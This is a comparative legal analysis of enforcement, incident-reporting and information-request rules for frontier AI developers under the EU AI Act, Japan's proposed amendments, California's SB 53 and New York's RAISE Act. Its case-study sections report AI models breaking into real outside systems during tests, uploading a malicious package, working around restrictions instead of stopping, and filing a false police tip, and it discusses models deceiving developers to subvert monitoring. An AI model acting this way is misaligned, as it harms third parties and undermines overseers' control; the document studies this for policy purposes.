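# Penalties and corrective orders for frontier AI developers under the EU AI Act and Japan's proposed rules

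## The two legal frameworks and the developers they cover

Frontier developers are companies that build or provide the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Safety rules for these companies have little effect unless an authority can find out what they are doing and act when they refuse to fix a fault. The European Union included such powers in its AI Act, adopted in 2024, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Japan passed an AI law in 2025 without any penalties. In November 2026, a Japanese government panel outlined a bill to add some, but the bill has not gone to parliament.

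Authorities can use their enforcement tools in sequence. For example, a company might report that its model broke into another firm's server while doing a job for a customer. Officials would then ask for the logs and the results of earlier safety tests. If the answers were inadequate, they could test the model themselves or, where the law allows it, visit the company's premises. If they decided that the safeguards were too weak, they could order the company to strengthen them or withdraw the model, and penalise it if it refused. The EU and Japan differ most over penalties. The Commission can fine a company for the weak safeguards themselves as well as for refusing to cooperate, while under the Japanese outline the authority could penalise only the refusal.

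### The EU AI Act

The relevant part of the AI Act regulates models, whatever products they are used in. Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many different downstream systems. Large language models are the standard example. A model that only plays chess would not qualify, however well it plays. As a rule of thumb, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines say that a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

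This broad class includes a much smaller one, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model belongs to the smaller class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That standard changes as the most advanced models improve and would be hard to apply by itself, so the legislators added a numerical threshold. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (additions and multiplications). The Commission can change this threshold without a new act of parliament.

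Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will meet it. Because developers plan their computing budgets in advance, the duty can apply before training has finished. The developer may argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists the factors the Commission should weigh, including the model's size, its results on capability tests and its reach. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it.

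The duties follow the same two tiers. Article 53 requires all providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements unless they carry systemic risk. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its hardware against theft and intrusion. Japanese officials studied this structure before they drafted their own law. A draft interim report from the Cabinet Office highlights the EU's requirements for documentation and training-data disclosure for all general-purpose models, and for model evaluation and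 incident reports for models above the 10^25 threshold.

The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, acting through its AI Office. National authorities supervise most AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that sorts job applications. If a recruitment firm builds such a program on another company's language model, a national authority supervises the program and the AI Office supervises the model. If one company makes both the model and the system, the Act gives the AI Office a role in supervising the system too.

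These rules took effect in stages. The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers for breaching them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so for now a model's release date can matter as much as its capabilities. The Commission's "Digital Omnibus" proposal of November 2025, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law, sought to postpone duties on high-risk AI systems and to give the AI Office more of the supervision of systems built on a provider's own model. It did not propose changing these three dates.

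### Japan's 2025 law

Japan's 2025 AI law began from a different concern. The first reason given for it in the official English outline, published by the government's Japanese Law Translation service, is that Japan "is lagging behind in AI development and use". The second is that many citizens are anxious about the technology. Parliament passed the law on 28 May 2025. It took effect in part on 4 June and in full on 1 September, according to the Cabinet Office (内閣府) overview, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*. Most of the law deals with how the government organises its own work on AI. It sets up a headquarters under the prime minister, with every cabinet minister as a member, and provides for a national AI plan.

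*AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), a report in the online newspaper 日本時事新聞, describes the two articles of Japan's AI law that concern companies, neither of which carries a penalty. Under Article 7, businesses that use AI are asked to cooperate with the measures of national and local government. Under Article 16, the state gathers information about AI development and use, and analyses cases in which someone's improper purpose or method has infringed people's rights and interests. It can then respond with guidance, advice, information and "other necessary measures".

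It was unclear from the start what "other necessary measures" would include. Before the bill passed, the legal blog Inside Privacy predicted that in egregious cases the government would issue guidance or publish the company's name. The guidelines that followed did not make the law stricter. *Still no fines, still no mandates*, an April 2026 briefing from the law firm Clifford Chance, describes them as encouraging each company to take voluntary measures suited to its circumstances, without defining what would be appropriate.

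Japan's law is deliberately soft. A summary of the expert report behind it, AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *中間とりまとめ 概要*, recommends state investigation and advice, business cooperation, and further study of the rules as risks develop. The law's supplementary provisions accordingly require the government to review how the law is working and take any measures needed. About a year after the law took full effect, the review turned to criminal penalties.

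### How Japan came to propose penalties

Pressure for penalties first came from the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, mainly over faked images and copyright infringement rather than catastrophic risk. Asia Today's *Japan ruling party seeks AI penalties over deepfakes, piracy* reported that the party's AI panel prepared recommendations in April 2026 for the government to consider adding penalties to the law. The party's white paper in May again raised the possibility of fines and stronger enforcement, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2026), and paired its AI agenda with stronger protection for creators' rights.

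By June the government's concern had shifted to cyberattacks that exploit AI. Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) describes a draft revision of the national AI plan that stressed these attacks, only six months after the original was finished. Officials had in mind advanced models such as Claude Mythos, made by the US developer Anthropic. When the Cabinet Office set up a working group in October to re-examine the legal system, its founding paper described highly capable AI that people might misuse, or that might behave unexpectedly, with grave danger to people's lives and physical safety. The resulting outline leaves deepfakes and copyright to existing law.

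The working group has seven members: three professors, two lawyers, the chief executive of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of the business federation Keidanren. Professor Shishido of the University of Tokyo chairs it. At the first meeting, on 28 October, members discussed the weaknesses of Article 16. 日本時事新聞 reports, from official minutes that do not name the speakers, that one member thought voluntary information-gathering worked in some places and not in others, and that some disclosure might now have to be legally required. Another noted that Article 16 presupposes an infringement that has already happened, so it is doubtful whether the state could request a report when harm is only threatened. A third problem was that Japan's sector laws, which cover industries such as finance and medicine, regulate activity close to the point of use, so no rules apply when a developer is building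 a model and experimenting with it.

Some members warned against treating every problem that involves AI as a matter for AI law, and some feared that companies would hold back if they could not tell whether the rules covered them. Another concern was that only domestic firms would bear the burden if Japan could not enforce the rules abroad.

On 11 November the secretariat responded with a grid that divided AI into systems above a certain level of performance and all others, and risks into certain specified ones and all others. Officials saw a strong need for binding law in only one of the four resulting categories, the specified risks of high-performance AI. Existing statutes and guidelines would cover the other three. The secretariat also proposed starting with companies that provide AI as a service, because criminal law and sector laws already apply to much of what users do. For the covered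 providers, it outlined a safety duty, reports to the state, recommendations, and orders backed by penalties. IT之家's *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施，拟修订法律应对拒不配合的恶意企业* (2026), a Chinese technology site's summary of a Kyodo news agency report, adds that the government wanted a way to deal with malicious companies that refuse to talk, and planned to publish a full reform plan by the end of the year.

The group heard six companies that day: NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, Google, and the Japanese arms of Anthropic and OpenAI. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026) reports that their submissions differed on which developers the rules should cover. Anthropic called developers' voluntary efforts insufficient and supported clear rules only for developers of the most advanced models. Google advised against a rigid approach and against pre-release duties. It also wanted safety standards to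 apply to every provider, regardless of size, home country, or whether it publishes its model's weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model. Both firms have obvious commercial interests here, since Anthropic's proposal would exempt smaller competitors and Google's would cover companies that offer free alternatives to its paid models.

The working group held its third meeting in writing on 18 November, with the draft outline circulated to members. The draft keeps the secretariat's sketch, divides reporting into reports of grave harm and answers to official demands, and gives Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) a larger role. It justifies binding rules by citing growing concern since the start of 2026 about AI-assisted cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and grave harm from AI that behaves in unforeseen ways. It also cites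 the duties already in force in the EU and California, and notes that some companies had declined to cooperate with inquiries under Article 16.

The group was otherwise reluctant to regulate. It wrote that regulating AI development or use as such would be inappropriate, and that Japan had no need to change its policy of promoting both. It would limit binding rules to risks that existing law cannot handle, or areas where harm on an unprecedented scale has become a concrete prospect. It also considered a single law for all AI risks, roughly what the EU has, inappropriate.

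The panel presented its outline of the bill on 27 November. Jiji Press (2026), in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, reported that providers of advanced AI services would have to take measures against cyberattacks, and that the drafters apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. A longer version of the same dispatch, Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026), adds the duty to report serious incidents and the government's power to issue recommendations and orders and impose penalties. IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), citing Kyodo, reports that the safety duty would require models to refuse questions about methods of cyberattack or the making of biological weapons, and companies to stop their AI from straying into other firms' servers. The outline thus covers the same range of dangers as the 18 November draft, although Jiji mentions only cyberattacks.

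The date the bill will reach parliament is less certain. Jiji reports only that the government wants to finalise it early and submit it. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) names the 2027 ordinary session, which would usually open in January. That would fit a reform plan due by the end of December, but the article is a secondary account on a small technology site, Paktechstan, and the date is best read as an intention.

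### Whom the Japanese rules would cover

The 18 November draft would cover a company only if it meets two tests. Its AI must be capable enough to play a central part in causing grave harm, and people in Japan must use the service to a certain extent. The drafters include the second test partly for fairness, since a company should be able to recognise that it has duties under Japanese law. The rules would apply to foreign providers that meet both tests, as they would to domestic ones. The group would consider exempting services whose design keeps the risk low, for example because they serve one narrow purpose.

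Neither test included a number on 18 November, and the reports on the 27 November outline do not give one either. IT之家 mentions an unspecified number of users in Japan, with detailed criteria to follow.

Domestic use matters more under Japan's proposed rules than under the EU AI Act. In the EU, a model that crosses the compute threshold falls into the stricter class even if it has very few customers, provided that its developer has put it on the EU market. Reach is only one factor the Commission considers when deciding whether to designate a model. Japan's rules would not cover a dangerous model with hardly any Japanese users. That limit makes sense if the harm comes through Japanese users, but it makes less sense for cyberattacks, since an attacker abroad can use such a model against a Japanese hospital. The draft refers to services that could cause grave harm in Japan, which might include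 this case, but the condition about domestic use suggests that it doesn't.

The missing capability figure reflects a real disagreement about compute. Officials showed the working group the foreign examples: 10^25 operations in the EU, and 10^26 in California and other US states with similar laws. The gap is wide enough to matter. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text therefore needs

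6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations,

which puts it well over the European line and well under the Californian one.

At the October meeting, a member objected that the computation needed would fall over time, so the law would also need categories based on measured capability. The objection is strong. If better methods let a developer reach the same capability with a tenth of the computation, a model that once needed 5 × 10^25 operations would need only 5 × 10^24. It would then fall below the threshold for the EU's presumption while remaining just as useful to an attacker. The Commission can still designate such a model or lower the threshold, but this works only if officials notice in time.

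A great advantage of compute is that a developer knows the figure and can work out before training starts whether the law will apply. Capability can be measured only by testing, and the results depend on who runs the tests and how hard they try. That uncertainty is awkward for a working group that has promised companies predictability and clear criteria. The government could remove it by telling each company that it is covered. Faisal reports a scheme like this, in which officials designate "specified service providers" by the size of their user base and the performance of their products. The news agency reports do not mention designation. If the bill does include it, companies would get certainty only after officials had measured these things, and a newly released model could go uncovered in the meantime.

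Many firms build on another company's model, such as a bank whose website chatbot runs on a model rented from OpenAI. The working group thought it reasonable for the upstream provider to take the safety measures. It urged caution about placing the same duties on a firm that merely incorporates an AI whose safety the law already secures, because doing so could hold back innovation. The EU reaches a similar result with more exact rules. The bank is not the model's provider, so it has none of the duties in Articles 53 and 55. It can become a provider if it retrains the model heavily, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines set the indicative threshold at one third of the computation used to train the original model. The Japanese draft has no such threshold, so it is hard to classify a firm that builds on another company's capable model but strips out its safeguards, since the upstream safety measures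 then no longer protect anyone.

Open-weight models make the difficulty worse. Anyone can download and run them, and members noted in October that the developer may be unknown. The Japanese draft covers providers of information-processing services that use AI, so a company that publishes a model's weights but runs no service might not fit that description. Under the EU Act, the same company would be the provider of a model on the market and would have the full set of duties if the model carries systemic risk. IT之家 reports that users of AI would face no penalties under the Japanese outline. If the publisher also falls outside the rules, no one would be responsible for the model under the new law unless another company offered it as a service.

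### The role of Japan's AI Safety Institute

The EU's AI Office has both expertise and legal power, but Japan seems likely to keep the two separate. AISI evaluates the safety of AI models, and its factsheet lists the guides it has published on safety evaluation and red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its flaws. It has no power to compel developers. The 18 November draft would expand AISI's role, though it does not specify how far, and reserves recommendations and orders for the state. According to Faisal, AISI would assess how capable a model is and whether its safeguards are adequate. In that case, its findings could determine both whether a company comes under the law and whether it has broken it, while a government department issued the orders.

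Such work needs staff, and the government was already discussing how to strengthen AISI in February and March 2026, about seven months before the working group on the law first met, according to the meeting dates in 内閣府's *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (2026). Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* also reports a plan to add staff. A capability-based threshold would increase the work, because someone would have to test a model to determine whether the law applies to it, whereas under the European presumption the developer only has to count the compute used in training.

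## Mandatory reporting of serious incidents

The EU AI Act, the Japanese outline and the laws of California and New York all include a duty on developers to report serious incidents unprompted, because an authority can't demand documents about an event it hasn't heard of. They differ on how serious an incident must be, and the two American states set very high thresholds. In 2026, models made by Anthropic broke into real outside systems during tests, and one sent a false tip to a police force. Only the EU AI Act gives a realistic basis for requiring a report of any of these events.

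### The duty in the EU AI Act

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents. They must report the relevant information and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act does not set a deadline in days for these reports.

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

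The word "indirectly" makes the definition fairly broad. If a model recommends the wrong dose and a nurse administers it, the model has indirectly led to any resulting harm. The definition excludes near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. The Act sets no monetary threshold for serious property damage.

The Act defines "serious incident" for AI systems, while Article 55 concerns the models inside them. A developer that only sells access to its model may first learn of an injury from press reports. The reporting duty also applies during development, so an accident in a safety test can count as much as one caused by a customer. The Act's preamble refers to incidents caused by "the development or use" of a model, and the Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run.

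### Deadlines in the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, puts numbers on "without undue delay". Its Safety and Security chapter sets the deadline for a first report by the type of harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights;
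- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

The deadline for reporting a power cut is shorter than the deadline for reporting a death, probably because a failing grid or a spreading cyberattack may still be getting worse. An early warning gives the authorities a chance to limit the damage.

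The five-day reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, which can be much later than the event. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start it. If criminals use a model to attack a company on 1 March, and the developer connects the attack to one of its accounts on 20 March, the report is due by 25 March.

The first report can be fairly basic. It gives the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement. It also describes the developer's actual or planned response and any action it recommends to the authorities. While the incident remains unresolved, the developer sends an update at least every four weeks, and it sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. By then it should have analysed the root cause, including any safeguards that failed or were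 bypassed. It should also describe related patterns, which can include data on near misses. The AI Office therefore learns of near misses through these reports only as background to a serious incident.

The reporting deadline depends on when the developer becomes aware of an incident, so it is of little use if the developer isn't looking for incidents. Under the Code, signatories should therefore look for them in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They should also make it easy for customers and other outsiders to report incidents.

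The Code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused. A signatory that files its report on day nine instead of day five has broken a commitment but not necessarily the law. To fine the company, the Commission would have to show that the delay was undue and therefore breached Article 55. The missed deadline would be good evidence, because the company had accepted five days as reasonable. The Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

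Meta must still report serious incidents because the Act requires it. It has no ready-made way to show that it complies, so it must demonstrate that its own methods are adequate. The Commission warns in its guidelines that companies in this position can expect more requests for information.

The Code also cannot enlarge the Act's definition of a serious incident. This matters most for the five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, because Article 3(49) does not list such breaches among its harms. If a model breaks into a server and damages nothing, a signatory could argue that no serious incident occurred and that it had nothing to report. The Commission could reply that the signatory had accepted a deadline for this type of event. The signatory's argument fits the Act's wording better, but it would be awkward to make in public.

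Article 73 contains a separate reporting duty, with similar deadlines, for high-risk AI systems, the class whose rules the Digital Omnibus sought to postpone. The provider must report to the national authority where the incident happened, normally within 15 days. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act itself sets these deadlines, so they bind every provider.

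One fault can trigger both duties. Suppose a recruitment firm's program unlawfully rejects applicants of one ethnic group because of a flaw in the language model it uses. The firm must report to the national authority under Article 73. If the model carries systemic risk, its developer must also report to the AI Office under Article 55 once it learns of the problem.

### What Japan has and has not settled

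Japan's current AI law does not require reports of serious incidents, but both November versions of the outline would add a reporting duty. The 18 November draft would require reports of grave harm. The 27 November version would cover serious incidents, according to Tuoi Tre News, or major accidents, according to IT之家. The bill has not gone to parliament, and the available accounts do not include what a report must contain, which office would receive it or how soon it would be due.

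The 18 November draft also does not say how many deaths or how much damage would count as grave. Later news reports use the words "incident" and "accident", which could cover more than the draft's "harm". For example, a model that enters a hospital's network without damaging anything has caused an incident, but arguably no harm. The change may only reflect the journalists' choice of words, so it is weak evidence that the duty has widened.

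The main unsettled question is whether near misses must be reported. The draft's reasoning suggests that they should be, because it says the government must be able to collect information quickly when grave harm has occurred or might occur. Yet the duty to report unprompted mentions only harm that has occurred. The drafters may intend the government to learn about threatened harm by asking companies for information. That would work for a danger officials already know about, such as a flaw reported in the newspapers, but not for a near miss that only the developer has seen.

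The draft is also unclear about whether a company can be penalised for concealing an incident that no one has asked about. One passage provides for penalties when a company breaches its duty to report, which suggests that the authority could penalise the company. Another describes penalties for companies that ignore an official request or recommendation, which suggests that the company would be safe until it refused an official request. The difference is important because a duty to report unprompted is mainly useful when officials do not yet know what to ask.

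Japan's personal information protection law offers a model for most of these details. It requires companies to report certain data leaks that have occurred or may have occurred. The official guidelines expect a preliminary report within about three to five days. A full report is due within 30 days, or 60 if someone may have acted maliciously. A similar rule for AI would let a company send a short warning before it understood the cause.

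### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

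The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or a developer's loss of control over a model, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but under the law that term covers only a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

One category of incident requires no injury. A developer must report a model that deceives the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. This category is the closest California comes to requiring reports of near misses. The legislators were right to include it, because a model that deceives its developer may give no other warning.

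A Californian report need only give the date, a plain description, why the event qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The Office can pass reports to other parts of government, but it has no power under SB 53 to order a fix. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the Office will publish anonymised yearly summaries. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report but face no such penalty.

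SB 53 also lets the attorney general penalise a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework, so a company that promises in its framework to report near misses can be held to that promise. This gives a voluntary commitment more direct legal force than the EU's Code has, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments agreed with the governor, it largely follows California's definitions. Developers must report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, a much shorter deadline than California's. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the version the legislature passed in June 2025.

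The amendments also narrowed what developers must report. The 2025 version required reports even when nobody was hurt. It covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. New York gave up this fairly broad rule on near misses to match California.

| Regime | Status on 5 December 2026 | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
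|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | In force; the Code is voluntary | Death, or serious harm to health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2, 5, 10 or 15 days after the developer learns of its model's involvement | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
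| Japanese outline | Proposal; no bill in parliament | Grave harm (18 November); serious incidents (reports on 27 November) | Not settled | The government; office not named | Not in the 18 November draft; Faisal reports 100 million yen for disobeying orders |
| California, SB 53 | In force | Injury or death from stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an appropriate authority | $1 million per violation |
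| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Largely as in California | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | Office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### Anthropic's 2026 incidents under each law

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the company's September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly,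 but it found no attempt at concealment.

A second report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, followed on 9 October. It described Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

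In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. *Fortune* reported in October that the tip had been marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

There is a good case that Anthropic should have reported the break-ins under the EU rules. It has signed the Code, and a model's break-in to someone else's system is a cyberattack even if the model misidentified its surroundings. If the breach was serious, the Code's five-day deadline applied. A duty to report is less certain under the Act alone, which would require the break-ins to have caused serious property damage or another listed harm. Exposing personal data might qualify as a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, but only if EU data protection law applied to the data. The Act's definition of a serious incident does not require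 the harm to occur in Europe.

The false tip is an easier case. Neither the Act nor the Code would have required a report, because the tip wasted some police time but injured no one and caused no serious damage. If detectives had acted on it and arrested an innocent person, the event would have been much more serious, even though the model's behavior would have been the same.

SB 53 would probably not have required a report of any of these events. Anthropic's revenue is far above the law's $500 million threshold, but the law covers an incident only if the model took more than 10^26 operations to train, which is doubtful for a small model such as Haiku 4.5. Incidents involving a larger model would probably not have qualified either, because no one was killed or physically injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The provision on deception fits somewhat better, since models that work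 around restrictions are getting past a control, but it applies only if the model deceives the developer and materially increases catastrophic risk. Anthropic found no concealment in the four break-ins.

New York's law was not yet in force, and the result would have been much the same if it had been. The June 2025 version might have covered the break-ins because the models acted on outside systems that no one meant them to touch. Anthropic would then have had 72 hours to report them. Even so, a prosecutor would have needed to show that the events pointed to an increased risk of critical harm, which the bill defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage.

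The safety duty in the Japanese outline, as IT之家 describes it, covers this kind of break-in, so the tests would suggest that the company's safeguards had failed. But if companies must report only incidents that have caused grave harm, the company might not have to tell the government about the break-in. Officials could then respond only if they heard about it in some other way. The drafters could fix this by requiring companies to report any failure of a required safeguard that affects an outside system.

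Where a law does apply, the deadline runs from when the company discovers the incident, so a late discovery delays the report. Suppose Anthropic had discovered a reportable break-in on 1 September, two months after it happened. The deadline would have been 4 September in New York, 6 September under the Code and 16 September in California. A company could therefore meet every deadline and still report more than two months after the incident. In the case of the false tip, some of the delay that angered the police was the time taken to notice the tip, which a tighter deadline would not have shortened.

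The police also had a complaint, which none of these reporting duties fully addresses. Each law requires the developer to inform an authority, but none includes a general duty to inform whoever the model affected. California's 24-hour rule could lead a developer to call the police, but only about an imminent danger to life. After a false tip or a break-in, the victim can often do the most with early notice, for example by discarding bad evidence or closing a hole in a network. A duty to notify victims would be simple to add and useful even when the harm is too small to interest a regulator.

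### What Anthropic and Google asked for in Japan

Anthropic asked for mandatory reporting of serious incidents at the working group's hearing on 11 November, a month after the company's second report. 日本時事新聞 reports that Anthropic also wanted the law to require a risk report from developers every six months. It proposed that one model evaluation and one report be valid in every country. Japan could also count reports under the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary G7 scheme in which companies describe how they manage AI risks, towards its legal reporting duties.

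Google was more reluctant. It wanted any incident reports Japan introduced to fit with existing cybersecurity incident reports, to reduce duplication, and to cover only cases such as those that had actually caused serious harm within Japan. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, asked the government to request only the information it needed and to avoid an excessive burden when companies hand over trade secrets. The Cabinet Office marked the submissions from OpenAI and Sakana AI as non-public, so their views on the subject are unknown.

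The table supports Anthropic's case for a single report. After one serious cyberattack, a company might have to report to the AI Office, two American states and eventually the Japanese government, while the engineers preparing those reports were also trying to contain the damage. A shared form would save time without depriving any authority of information. The 18 November draft is consistent with this proposal, since it promises to align Japan's rules with those abroad and to avoid duplicate procedures.

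Jurisdictions that share a reporting form may still require reports of different events. If Japan accepted Californian reports in place of its own, it would receive nothing about events that California does not treat as critical, which probably include the 2026 break-ins. Mutual recognition works only if each jurisdiction decides for itself when a report is due and accepts a foreign document that contains the necessary facts.

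The Hiroshima proposal is weaker. A company's general account of its safety practices might reasonably replace part of a six-monthly risk report, but not a warning about a specific recent incident, such as an attack by a model on a hospital. Anthropic may have intended the account to replace only part of the risk report, but a bill would have to say so explicitly.

Google's concern about the volume of reports is reasonable, because developers run enormous numbers of tests and models misbehave in many of them. If every odd action led to a report, a small office in Tokyo would spend its time on trivial reports and might miss a serious one. A rule based on actual harm is also clearer, because a company can usually tell more easily whether someone was hurt than whether someone might have been.

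But Google's limits would exclude the events that are most useful for prevention. None of the known harm in the Anthropic cases occurred in Japan, and probably none of it was serious. Yet a model that breaks into a company's server in America can do the same in Osaka, because the same software runs in both places. If developers had to report only serious harm in Japan, Japanese officials would learn about the weakness only after someone there had been seriously harmed.

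AI developers' incident reports also overlap less with cybersecurity reports than they appear to. Cybersecurity reports usually come from the organisation that was attacked, which can describe the damage but may not know that an AI model caused it. The developer has the model's logs and can explain the purpose of the model's actions. If both send a report, the government learns more than it would from either one alone.

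As a reasonable compromise between the two companies' positions, developers could report actual grave harm within days, wherever it occurred, if the same model is in use in Japan. They could include near misses in the six-monthly risk report that Anthropic proposed, and give early notice only when a model had reached an outside system without permission. That would keep the number of urgent reports small and still cover the 2026 break-ins.

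### Whether penalties discourage companies from looking

When a reporting deadline starts at discovery, developers have an incentive not to look for incidents. A developer that searches its logs carefully will find more incidents, have to file more reports and run more risk of missing a deadline. Under SB 53, one that barely searches has no duty to report an incident until it discovers it. Higher penalties for late reports strengthen this incentive, because they apply only to incidents the developer has found.

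Anthropic's October disclosures came, as the report's title indicates, from an investigation of its own evaluations and internal use. The false tip had gone unnoticed for weeks, and a less thorough company might never have found it. The disclosures brought Anthropic bad headlines and a rebuke from the police. If each discovery had also carried a possible fine, the company's lawyers would have had a reason to keep the investigation narrow.

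Aviation regulators faced the same problem. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report safety problems to a confidential system run by NASA, which does not regulate them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a sanction for it, unless it involved a crime or an accident. AI differs from aviation because a few large companies hold nearly all the evidence and have stronger commercial reasons than pilots to hide it. Still, the principle of protecting prompt reports of near misses and punishing concealment would apply fairly well to AI.

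The EU partly deals with the problem by asking signatories of the Code to look for incidents, so failing to search breaks a commitment. But if a company's report shows that its safeguards were weak, the Commission can use it as the starting point for a fine for breaching Article 55. A company that fears this may count fewer incidents as serious.

Companies would have less reason to fear reporting incidents honestly under Japan's proposed penalties, because a company could admit that its safeguards had failed and then fix them without being punished for the failure. This would not help if the company never looked for incidents. Japan would therefore need to make monitoring part of the safety duty, so that officials could first recommend and then order that a company search properly.

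## Government demands for information and false or missing answers

A developer that reports an incident may leave out whatever looks worst. Officials therefore need a power to ask their own questions and a way to punish a company that ignores them or answers falsely. The European Commission has had this power over developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, the date artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 91* gives for the relevant article of the AI Act. The Japanese government can ask questions but cannot compel answers, and the Japanese outline would allow it to do so.

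### How the Commission requests information

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 already require providers to write. For any general-purpose model, this covers the model's architecture and size, the origin of its training data, and the computation and energy used in training. Providers of models with systemic risk must also document their evaluation results and how they attacked the model to find weaknesses. A company that complies with the Act already has this documentation, so handing it over takes little work.

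The Commission may also make a much broader request, for "any additional information" it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. If a model broke into an outside server, officials could ask for logs of its actions, the instructions it had received, and internal messages about whether the safeguards were good enough. The information must be necessary for assessing compliance, so the Commission could not demand marketing plans that have no bearing on it. But the Commission does not need to show that anyone has suffered harm, or even that it suspects a breach.

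Before it sends a request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. This step is optional, and Article 91 has no rules for conducting it. Its obvious use is to find out which records exist, because a demand for "all safety tests" might produce millions of files, too many to read. But a company can use the talks to delay. It may also be harder to fine a company for a misleading remark in a conversation than for a misleading answer to a formal request, so officials would be wise to repeat important questions in writing.

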